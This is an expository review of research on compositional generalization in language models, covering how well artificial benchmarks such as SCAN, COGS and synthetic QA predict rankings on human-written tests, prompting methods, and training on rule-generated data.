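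The average for artificial splits mostly reflects SCAN, which supplies eight of the ten. COGS is quite different, and its average agreement with the other datasets, 0.36, is the highest of the four. On the mean scores, the COGS generalization set has an average τ of 0.56 with the eight human-written splits, not far below the 0.66 that those splits have with one another. A researcher could therefore have used COGS to predict rankings on GeoQuery or Spider almost as well as with another human-written split.

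Models ranked similarly on SCAN and NACS only on the length splits, even though NACS is the same data with inputs and outputs reversed. For example, BART got 0.4% of the "jump" commands right on SCAN and 67.6% on NACS. The rankings on NACS were closer to those on the other datasets than to those on SCAN.

High agreement also doesn't show that two tests both measure composition. Half of the ten best-matching pairs match a random or standard split with a compositional one, such as GeoQuery's standard split with Spider's template split (0.84). A random split requires little recombination, so the two splits in these pairs probably agree because both depend on general skill at the task, such as understanding the question and writing a well-formed query. BART, for instance, adds or drops parentheses on GeoQuery's standard split as well as on its compositional ones.

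Rankings can also depend on how researchers score the answers. On COGS, T5 often places spaces differently from the reference answers. If these differences counted as errors, its score on the generalization set would fall from 82.9% to zero, and it would drop from first place to last.

The paper's abstract and conclusion contradict each other about human-written data. According to the abstract, human-written datasets agree more with each other than with artificial ones. According to the conclusion, comparing data of the same type does not make the results more consistent. The averages support the abstract on human-written data, but artificial datasets agree with each other barely more than with human-written ones.

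### Replacing the words

*The Validity of Evaluation Results* also extended the invented-word experiment from COGS to two GeoQuery splits and SCAN's "turn left" split, to see whether unfamiliar words would change the models' rankings.

Changing only a test's vocabulary changed how models ranked. On the original COGS generalization set, T5 and BART were well ahead of the transformer without pretraining. When the new words were strings of alternating consonants and vowels, that transformer came first with 57.6%, followed by T5 with 50.0% and BART with 44.5%. On SCAN's "turn left" split, T5 dropped from first place to fifth after the vocabulary changed. The concurrence between the original and altered versions was moderate for GeoQuery (0.54–0.69) and COGS (about 0.6) but low for SCAN (0.23–0.29).

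The researchers conclude that controlling the vocabulary can make results more consistent, but their evidence is weak. Average agreement among the splits they altered fell from 0.49 to 0.41. With SCAN excluded, it rose from 0.63 to 0.66, and agreement with the unaltered splits rose from 0.25 to 0.26. These gains are very small for a study with six models. Many more pairs of splits passed the threshold of 0.7, but each altered split came in two versions, which by itself raises the count.

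### Artificial tests that agree with a human-written one

Liu and colleagues, who introduced concurrence, reported results more favorable to artificial tests. They compared 20 models from 2016 to 2020 on 32 question-answering tests, in which each answer is a word or phrase from a given passage. The tests used ordinary splits, so they did not target new combinations. Six human-written tests ranked the models similarly (τ from 0.69 to 0.94), even though some focused on arithmetic or on combining facts from several places.

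Liu and colleagues then looked for the simplest artificial test that would rank models as SQuAD does, a popular human-written test based on Wikipedia. Their first attempt, FuzzySyntheticQA, has passages of 150 random words. To make a question, a program takes the words around the answer, replaces some with related words, drops others and shuffles the order slightly. The model must find the matching place in the passage.

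Ten of the 20 models were not pretrained, and this nonsense test ranked them much as SQuAD does. Calculated from the published scores, τ for these models is 0.78, with only 5 of the 45 pairs in opposite orders on the two tests. For the ten pretrained models, τ is −0.24, with 28 of the 45 pairs in opposite orders. Several strong pretrained models scored below 1% on the nonsense test, which looks more like failed training than a lack of ability. For example, the larger version of RoBERTa scored 0.5%, while the smaller version scored 44.9%.

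To check whether random words caused the mismatch, Liu and colleagues replaced the passages with real paragraphs from Wikipedia. The concurrence for pretrained models was still negative, at −0.19.

A second artificial test, WikidataSyntheticQA, ranked models much more like SQuAD did, though its passages are far from normal English. A program builds them from facts in Wikidata, a public database, writing each fact as a short string such as "Mae Jemison birthplace Decatur". The questions are similar strings with a blank to fill in. They often use different names for the same thing, reverse a relation (such as "employer" to "employee") or replace a name with a broader term, such as "space agency" for NASA. Among all 20 models, only 13 of the 190 pairs of models are ordered differently than on SQuAD, which gives a τ of 0.86. Liu and colleagues suggest that the test agrees with SQuAD because answering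 its questions requires knowledge of how words relate, which pretraining provides. When they removed the alternative names, every model scored nearly 100%, so the test could no longer rank them.

### bAbI and Dyna-bAbI

The same thing happened with bAbI, an older set of artificial tasks about very simple stories. In one task, a few sentences describe people moving between rooms, and the model has to say where one of them is. With 900 training examples, 18 of the 20 models answered every question correctly. The other two were versions of SpanBERT, and the larger one scored 61% even though it was second best on SQuAD. Across the bAbI tasks that Liu and colleagues used, models tended to score either nearly 100% or close to chance, and with 9,000 examples almost all of them were nearly perfect, so the tasks agreed poorly with human-written tests.

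Tamari, Richardson and colleagues (2021) found in *Dyna-bAbI* that the small world of bAbI could produce a much better test. They trained models on the original tasks and tested them on stories that mixed skills from different tasks. A model might have to track an object and work out whom "he" refers to in the same story, after training on each skill separately. On a mixture of seven tasks, the accuracy of STM, then the best specialized model for bAbI, fell from 99.4% to 26.7%, while T5's fell from 99.8% to 62.7%.

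The new tests' rankings also matched SQuAD's more closely. For the original tasks, τ ranged from −0.35 to 0.03. It rose to 0.51 with a mixture of two tasks and to 0.78 with a mixture of seven. A test that only ranked all ten pretrained models above the other ten would reach about 0.53, so pretraining could explain all of the rise to 0.51 but not all of the rise to 0.78.

Tamari and colleagues recommend compositional generalization as a principle for designing artificial tests that agree with natural ones. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of compositional generalization from the effect of difficulty. The mixed stories were also harder, and a test is more likely to rank models correctly when they don't all score 100%.

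### Small tasks as a guide to large models

Since 2024, the same question has become a practical one for people who design language models. Training a large model to compare two designs is very expensive, so they first test new designs on small artificial tasks. Most of these tasks test remembering or copying symbols rather than compositional generalization, but they too are useful only if they rank designs correctly.

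*Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (2024) reports a correlation between scores on such tasks and how well larger models predict text, based on more than 500 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Later researchers have adopted this as a working assumption. For example, *Improved state mixing in higher-order and block diagonal linear recurrent networks* (2026) uses tasks from the same collection to compare its designs. *CogScale* (2026) offers 14 artificial tasks as a "sanity check" to weed out designs that fail at basics before large-scale training, which doesn't require the tasks to rank the remaining designs correctly.

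Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, checked some predictions at a much larger scale. On artificial tasks, with networks of at most 100 million parameters, Allen-Zhu had found a benefit from Canon layers, a cheap addition that mixes information from the three preceding tokens (words or pieces of words) into each token. The small tasks also predicted that Canon layers would let a simple linear model match a more elaborate one. (Linear models compress what they have read into a memory of fixed size, whereas a transformer can look back at every token.)

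Allen-Zhu then trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one or two trillion tokens of web text, and the predictions largely held. In every setting, the worst transformer with Canon layers had a higher average score on 13 standard benchmarks than the best one without them. The two linear models scored within 0.3 points of each other. The artificial tasks predicted these results better than a medium-sized experiment on 100 billion tokens of real text, which had not shown most of the differences. One reason, according to an earlier part of the series, *Physics of Language Models* (2025), is that differences between designs on artificial tasks can be as large as 90% versus 5%, while ordinary web text contains few examples that require reasoning.

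This is good evidence that a small artificial task can predict something about large models, but it covers only four design families. Allen-Zhu had also developed some of the winning designs on the artificial tasks, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the tasks would rank designs from elsewhere.

The study also compares two generated tests of memory. One hides a strange sentence about a "magic number" in a long text, and the model must recall the number. With 500 tokens of text, all 24 types of model that Allen-Zhu compared scored at least 99.4%. The other scatters five ordinary statements about people's birth years through unrelated Wikipedia text, and the model must recall one of the years. With 500 tokens, transformers scored at least 99.5% on this test, while linear models scored between 72% and 98%. With 2,000 tokens, no linear model exceeded 73.3%. Allen-Zhu's explanation is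 that a model easily learns to keep the strange sentence because it stands out, whereas a birth year looks like the text around it.

This weakness did not show up in standard benchmarks either. One 8-billion-parameter linear model averaged 67.9 on the benchmarks, compared with 67.1 for a transformer, but it retrieved the right birth year only 68.2% of the time, compared with 98.2% for the transformer. Two sound tests can therefore rank the same models in opposite orders because they measure different abilities.

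In *Tasklets*, Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) ran 24 architectures on 16 small artificial tasks and also found that the tasks ranked models differently. Models with attention did best at recalling and copying symbols but scored close to zero on tasks such as keeping a running total, where older recurrent networks like the LSTM did much better. Low agreement between these tasks is not evidence that either kind is faulty. Zuhri and colleagues did not test whether their results predict performance on ordinary text.

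### Artificial or narrow?

The tests' narrowness explains the poor agreement better than their artificiality does. FuzzySyntheticQA agreed poorly with SQuAD even though it uses real Wikipedia passages, while WikidataSyntheticQA agreed closely with SQuAD even though it contains no normal sentences. COGS, whose generated sentences cover far more of English grammar than SCAN's commands, ranks models much more like the human-written datasets do. SCAN, the original bAbI tasks and the magic-number test each leave out most of what makes ordinary language difficult. On many of their tasks, nearly all models succeed or nearly all fail, so the scores barely separate the models.

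The two properties are hard to separate in practice, because a generated test contains only the variety that someone has written rules for. None of these experiments varied breadth alone across a large set of models. GeoQuery and Spider may also rank models similarly for reasons unrelated to human authorship, since both require models to write database queries and Shaw and colleagues made the compositional splits for both.

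Broadening an artificial test also makes it harder to isolate the ability to compose. WikidataSyntheticQA probably ranks models much as SQuAD does because models do better on it when they have learned more about words in pretraining. Artificial tests were originally favored because they separate such knowledge from the ability to compose. A test designed to predict which model will do best on real text will therefore tend to measure many abilities at once, and a low score on it will be weaker evidence about whether a model can combine familiar parts.

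## What large language models change

Large language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, so they already know a lot of English when they take an artificial test. Researchers can't keep phrases like "jump twice" out of the training data, so a high SCAN score doesn't by itself show that a model can interpret combinations it has never seen. Because the models already know English, researchers can also use artificial data to teach them how to combine what they know, and then check whether they do better on real text.

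### Solving SCAN with a prompt

By 2022, a general language model could solve SCAN without any training on the task. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used code-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had adapted to computer code, and explained SCAN to it in prompts. Their method, least-to-most prompting, has two stages:

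1. The model splits a command into a list of simpler commands, guided by eight examples of such lists.
2. It translates the commands on the list in order, guided by 14 example translations. Each answer goes into the prompt for the next command, and the full command comes last.

For "look around right thrice and walk twice", the steps are:

```
look right                    →  TURN_RIGHT + LOOK
look around right             →  (TURN_RIGHT + LOOK) * 4
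look around right thrice      →  (TURN_RIGHT + LOOK) * 4 * 3
walk twice                    →  WALK * 2
the full command              →  (TURN_RIGHT + LOOK) * 4 * 3 + WALK * 2
```

TURN_RIGHT is the same action as RTURN, and the asterisk is Python shorthand for repetition. A script expands the last line into 26 actions.

The table gives accuracies on SCAN's length split. The figures for text-davinci-002 come from a random sample of 100 commands.

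| Prompt | code-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 translations | 16.7% | 6.0% | 0.4% |
| 14 translations with explanations | 16.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Least-to-most | 99.7% | 76.0% | 60.7% |

All three methods used the Python shorthand, and the last two used the same explained translations. The gain from 16.2% to 99.7% must therefore come from splitting the command and solving the pieces in order.

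The prompt already shows how to do most of the splitting. One of its eight examples is "look around right thrice and walk", which is the command above without its last word. According to *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020), most of the length split's test commands contain phrases like "look around right thrice", and its training commands do not. The example therefore shows the right order for applying "around" and "thrice", which SCAN's training data does not determine.

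The model still had to extend the 14 example translations to other verbs and apply "thrice" to an answer it had just worked out. None of the examples combines "around" with "twice" or "thrice", and none has more than eight actions, while the test commands need at least 24. The model made 13 errors on the 3,920 test commands, none of them in splitting the commands. In six it miscounted repetitions, for example writing nine instead of twelve (four times three), and in seven it treated "after" as "and".

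These results show that the model could follow a compositional procedure, but they give less evidence about whether it could have found the procedure itself. The adults who learned invented words for colored circles also had 14 examples, but nobody showed them how to split an instruction. Their results are therefore best compared with the row with translations only, where code-davinci-002 got 16.7%, although the two tasks differ in many ways.

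This method also has few chances to make a mistake on SCAN, because a command needs at most seven steps. Zhou and colleagues tested the same model on joining the last letters of the words in a list. It split the lists perfectly, but accuracy fell from 94.0% for four words to 74.0% for twelve, mostly because the model dropped or added a letter while joining. A success rate of 97–98% per step would produce roughly this decline.

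### CFQ and COGS

CFQ and COGS needed a more elaborate version of the method. Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, identify three difficulties that SCAN doesn't have. English sentences are harder to split than SCAN commands, and the datasets contain too many verbs and relations to explain in one prompt. The translation of a phrase can also depend on its context. In one CFQ question, "a art director" becomes `?x1 a art_director`, but in another, which mentions "a art director and editor of M0", it becomes `?x0 art_directed M0`. (A linguist might reply that "a art director" isn't a complete phrase in the second question.)

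To solve this, they had code-davinci-002 parse each sentence first, using separate prompts for steps such as finding clauses and noun phrases. A program then selected examples that matched the parts of the sentence, from a pool of 1,000 for CFQ and 89 for COGS. Finally, the model translated a series of increasingly complex sentences. For CFQ, it might start with "What was directed by M3" and work up to the full question. Because each step was a whole sentence, the model always had some context.

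The method scored 95.0% on CFQ's maximum compound divergence splits, where the best earlier system had reached 90.9%, and 99.2% on the COGS generalization set. Splitting mattered less than on SCAN. On a sample of 500 CFQ questions, the model got 80.8% right with well-chosen examples alone, 87.2% with explanations added and 94.4% with the full method. (The first two figures each combine 16 attempts per question by vote.)

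Drozdov and colleagues also simplified the outputs by giving 52 database relations readable names, removing redundant conditions from CFQ queries, and using the variable-free notation for COGS. When they trained T5-Base on CFQ with the same changes, its scores stayed within one or two points of the published ones, so the changes don't make CFQ easier for every model. They may still help a prompted model, which can guess a name like `art_directed` from the English.

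Some of the composition also happened outside the model. COGS nests clauses up to twelve deep, so the researchers used a prompt that removes the outermost clause and repeated it until no clauses were left. The model therefore had to recognize only one clause at a time. The 99.2% score is for the whole system, and it doesn't show that the model could interpret twelve nested clauses at once.

### Newer models

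Scores on SCAN, COGS and CFQ for the leading models of 2026 seem scarce, perhaps because the 2022 results left so little room for improvement. Some recent work relies on old evidence instead. *CompoST* (2025), for example, describes a consistent difficulty across architectures, including large transformers, but the results it cites are for BERT, convolutional networks and the first models tested on CFQ and COGS. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) notes that earlier analyses mostly used supervised training or tightly controlled settings. Those analyses don't directly address how post-training, the training a language model gets after it learns to predict text, affects its ability to combine skills.

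The most direct recent figures are for two fairly small models from 2024. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (May 2026), Fu and Liu compare two ways of training them on the old benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the reference answers piece by piece. Reinforcement learning, which Fu and Liu applied after a round of supervised fine-tuning, has the model write several answers of its own and rewards the correct ones. Each cell gives the accuracy with supervised fine-tuning alone, then the accuracy after reinforcement learning.

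| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length | 11.9% / 18.5% | 18.4% / 22.7% |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0% / 71.5% | 78.1% / 79.1% |
| COGS | 81.1% / 83.9% | 82.1% / 83.2% |
| CFQ, MCD | 81.1% / 83.1% | 78.7% / 80.5% |
| GeoQuery, template | 50.4% / 52.5% | 73.7% / 75.3% |
| GeoQuery, length | 43.2% / 45.9% | 28.2% / 32.1% |

Larger models and more pretraining have helped much more on some tests than on others. T5-Base averaged 34.6% on CFQ's MCD splits, and the larger models score more than twice that, but they do about the same as T5-Base's 14.4% on SCAN's length split. SCAN is the simplest of the datasets but remains the hardest for fine-tuned models, even though an older model solved it with a good prompt. Qwen also beats Llama on SCAN's length split but does worse than Llama on GeoQuery's, so SCAN would again have been a poor guide to performance on human-written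 questions.

Reinforcement learning helped on every test, but mostly by a few points. Fu and Liu found that when supervised models got a new combination wrong, they tended to fall back on structures from training. When both kinds of model had several tries at a question, they did about equally well. Reinforcement learning therefore seems mainly to have made the models more likely to give on the first try a correct answer they could already produce some of the time.

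A newer model had trouble with a test very similar to SCAN's "jump" split. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3.5-2B to write Bash pipelines, in which each command passes its output to the next. For example, a request to output the first five lines and then sort them in descending order becomes `head -5 | sort -r`. The model first learned 119 commands one at a time and then practiced pipelines of two to four commands, but those pipelines left out 30 of the commands.

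On pipelines of two to six commands, the model got 88% right when it had been trained on all the commands in combination, 73% when one was new to pipelines, and 46% when all were. These scores are much higher than the 1.2% that the best of Lake and Baroni's networks scored on "jump", and people actually use these commands. But the model, a small one from 2026, could use a command correctly by itself and still often fail to use it in a longer program.

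These are all small models, so their scores don't show what the largest ones can do. Current models are also no longer trained only on natural text. The Qwen3 models and Phi-4-mini-reasoning, for example, had extensive post-training on artificial reasoning data. If such a model does well on an artificial test, its success may be partly due to that earlier training.

### Training on invented worlds

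The best evidence that artificial training can help with real text comes from a study published in March 2026. Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, trained small language models on rule-generated puzzles and tested them on questions that require facts from several passages. They used four kinds of puzzle, with about 10,000 training examples of each:

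- PhantomWiki is an invented encyclopedia. Each of its worlds has 25 fictional people, and a typical question asks for the nephew of the friend of the person who likes birdwatching.
- GSM-∞ consists of arithmetic word problems that take between 2 and 20 operations.
- A family task gives a random family tree and asks how two people in it are related.
- A logic task gives statements by several people and asks who is lying.

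They used reinforcement learning and rewarded only the final answer. None of the puzzles contained facts that would help on the tests.

The main models had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Kabra and colleagues tested them on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks, including HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, which are based on Wikipedia. One HotpotQA question asks which towns besides Yodobashi merged into the ward that a Japanese electronics chain is named after. The models received all the necessary passages along with irrelevant ones, so they didn't need to recall the facts from training. F1 scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how closely an answer matches the reference answer.

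Training on each kind of puzzle improved performance on all five benchmarks, and the smallest models benefited most. After training on PhantomWiki, Qwen3-0.6B improved by 56% to 131%, depending on the benchmark, relative to low starting scores such as 0.36 on HotpotQA and 0.14 on MuSiQue. Training on real questions of the same kind as the test worked better.

A model can also gain points by learning to put its answer in the tags that the scoring program reads. To measure this effect, Kabra and colleagues trained the models with a reward for using the right tags, whether or not the answer was correct. With this training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's score on HotpotQA rose from 0.02 to 0.43, which means that much of its apparent improvement in reasoning came from learning the format.

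The table compares this control with training on the arithmetic problems, using the two Qwen3 models' HotpotQA scores. The standard errors for the untrained and format-only models are about 0.02.

| Model | Before training | Format reward only | Arithmetic, supervised | Arithmetic, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

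The smaller model's gain is clear evidence of transfer, since format explains little of it. Kabra and colleagues attribute all of the improvement in both Qwen3 models to learning to combine knowledge. That seems too strong for the larger model, which gained 0.05 from the format reward and 0.07 from arithmetic, though the format gain could be partly chance.

Other results support their explanation. The models improved on fictional worlds they hadn't seen and on puzzles with more steps than any in training. MuSiQue also provides the answers to the steps within each question, and the models' written reasoning contained more of these intermediate answers as training went on. The increase is hard to explain by format, but it could partly reflect a general habit of working more carefully, which would help with many tasks that have little to do with combining facts.

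Supervised training on arithmetic, in which Qwen3-0.6B imitated worked solutions, raised its accuracy on new problems from 2% to 77%. Reinforcement learning on arithmetic raised it only to 65%, but the model trained that way did much better on HotpotQA. As with the SCAN specialists, the model that did better on the artificial task did worse on real text.

### Choosing varied examples

*Finding needles in a haystack* (Oren, Herzig and Berant, 2021), an earlier paper, tested new combinations more directly in human-written questions about hotels, restaurants, books, films, music and people. The researchers had 1,619 human-written questions with matching queries for training, and a grammar that could produce millions of artificial ones. Where a person wrote "can you find a hotel that accepts dogs?", the grammar produced "what hotels having pets allowed?"

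They reduced each query to an abstract pattern and excluded the patterns in the compositional test from both the human-written and the artificial training data. They then trained a pretrained model first on artificial questions, then on human-written ones.

The 5.8 million artificial examples covered only 251 patterns, some far more common than others. A random sample therefore consists mostly of examples of the common patterns. The researchers' most successful alternative was to pick a pattern first, with each about equally likely, and then pick an example of it.

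| Artificial examples | Accuracy on new patterns | Accuracy on familiar patterns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1% | 81.2% |
| 2,000, random | 14.8% | 71.5% |
| 5,000, random | 22.2% | 78.9% |
| 1 million, random | 37.7% | 85.0% |
| 2,000, varied | 27.8% | 80.7% |
| 5,000, varied | 41.4% | 83.4% |

The model did at least as well on new patterns with 5,000 varied examples as with a million random ones. This agrees with Moisio and colleagues' findings on varied training data and extends them to questions that people wrote. A small random sample of artificial data made the model worse on both tests.

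Oren and colleagues also classified the remaining errors by hand. After training on 5,000 random examples, 30% of the errors they examined were structural, such as misplaced parentheses. After training on 5,000 varied examples, none were structural, and 92% were failures to match the question to the right information, such as omitting a filter. They examined only 40 predictions per model, but the results suggest that the varied examples taught the model how to build a query and did much less to teach it what people mean by their words.

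### Labels that a model builds itself

Researchers can also combine natural parts by an artificial rule. Shin and colleagues, who include SCAN's co-creator Brenden Lake, tried this with the pipelines and with MuSiQue. For the pipelines, they joined the model's own commands for the individual steps. Suppose a MuSiQue question is "In what year did the person who issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763 die?" The model first answers who issued it (King George III) and then in what year he died (1820). The researchers use 1820 as the label for the original question and train the model to answer such questions directly.

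Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters improved at answering MuSiQue questions directly. Their accuracy on four-step questions rose even while they were training only on two- and three-step questions. They made little progress when they instead learned from their own direct answers to the full questions.

The labels didn't have to be very accurate. In the first round, 45% of the smallest model's labels were right, compared with 65% of the largest model's, and the smallest model gained least. Shin and colleagues describe the reliability of the labels with a simple bound:

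$$\rho \le \varepsilon + \xi$$

Here ρ is the share of wrong labels, ε the share with at least one wrong part, and ξ the share for which the rule would give a wrong answer even if every part were right. If ε + ξ is smaller than the model's error rate when it answers the same questions directly, the combined labels are more accurate than those answers.

Addition shows how a rule for combining answers can fail even when each answer is correct. To label 1160 + 2245, one rule adds 11 and 22, then 60 and 45, and joins the results. This gives 33105 instead of 3405 because the rule ignores the carry between the halves. It treats the problem as more local than it is, as does translating an idiom word for word. Filtering out such cases restored progress, and the model still learned to solve sums with these carries, probably because it had practiced carrying elsewhere in the number.

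Filtering doesn't always solve the problem. In another task, the model had to find the longest run of identical symbols in a string. The rule joined two strings and kept the longer of their two runs, so its label was always wrong when a longer run crossed the join. Accuracy on those cases fell almost to zero once the run was three symbols longer than the longest run in either part. The pipelines had the same weakness, since the model did worst with commands that never appeared in the combined labels.

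Combined labels can also prepare a model for reinforcement learning. On chains of five string operations, a model trained directly by reinforcement learning never produced a right answer and so never received a reward. After brief training on combined labels, 77% of which were correct, it improved steadily during reinforcement learning.

### Formal languages before English

All of these models were trained on a lot of natural text before they were trained on artificial data. Other researchers reverse the order and train models first on a formal language, a set of symbol strings that follow strict rules, such as correctly nested brackets. They call this pre-pretraining because it comes before the usual pretraining on text.

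Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) found in *Between Circuits and Chomsky* that training a model on formal language before English can work better than the same amount of extra training on English. Their model had 1 billion parameters and learned from about 1.6 billion tokens of natural text. When trained on formal language first, it predicted text equally well and generalized better on linguistic tests with a 33% smaller token budget. The attention components it acquired from the formal language remained important for its performance on grammar tests, which is evidence that it reused what it had learned.

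*Logic Before Language* (2026) first trained models on formal logical derivations, which share more with sentences than brackets do, such as the need to keep track of what each variable stands for. In experiments with up to 100 billion tokens, these models reached 80% accuracy on linguistic tasks with 36 billion fewer tokens than models without this preparation.

The findings are inconsistent, however. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) concludes from several languages that the method doesn't always help, and points out that the 33% saving rests on a single training run. It also cites conflicting results about which formal languages work best, and a 2025 study in which some formal languages gave the model richer representations of words but no direct benefit for English. None of these results comes from a compositional split, so they show that artificial training can make natural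 text easier to learn, but not that it helps models handle new combinations.

### Why training can help where specialized designs failed

These gains are consistent with the failures of models built for SCAN, such as CGPS, on human-written questions, since those models had no pretraining to prepare them for the many ways people word a question. A pretrained model already handles much of this variation, so artificial data only has to teach it how to combine the parts.

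Two results fit this explanation especially well. When Qiu and colleagues trained T5 on artificial combinations, it also improved on requests whose wording their grammar couldn't handle. In the experiment with varied examples, structural mistakes disappeared, but mistakes about what the words referred to remained.

The formal-language experiments show that natural text doesn't have to come first in training. Getting plenty of it at some stage seems to be what matters, and the specialist SCAN models never did.

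Pretraining alone isn't enough, though. The two arithmetic experiments started from the same pretrained Qwen3-0.6B, but supervised training improved it on HotpotQA only a third as much as reinforcement learning did. Supervised training also made Qwen3-1.7B slightly worse. This may be because imitation also teaches a model the narrow style of the artificial solutions, while a reward for the final answer lets it keep its own way of writing. Supervised training did work for Qiu and colleagues and for Oren and colleagues, but they mixed in human-written examples or added them afterward. That may have kept their models from adapting too closely to the artificial data, though none of these studies tested this directly.

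The artificial examples also have to be correct and contain enough variety. GECA, the recombination method that had lowered some of T5's GeoQuery scores, also did not improve Oren and colleagues' results on new patterns (19.7% with it, 20.1% without).

A related failure occurred with data that a language model had written. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis*, trained Llama-3-8B Instruct on 4,000 examples that each combined skills, such as calculation and debugging. Its score on WildBench, a test of complex instructions, rose from 34.2 to 36.3. When the model was trained instead on 52,000 examples from Alpaca, an older dataset of general instructions, the score fell to 5.0. Wei and colleagues attribute the fall to Alpaca's lack of examples that combine skills, but the quality of its answers may matter just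 as much.

These results also cover only one kind of combination. To find the nephew of a birdwatcher's friend, a model can work from the innermost phrase outward, as in arithmetic. Kabra and colleagues showed that training on such questions helps models answer real ones with a similar structure. They didn't test whether it helps with phrases whose meaning depends on the rest of the sentence, or whether training on so many regular combinations makes a model interpret idioms more literally.
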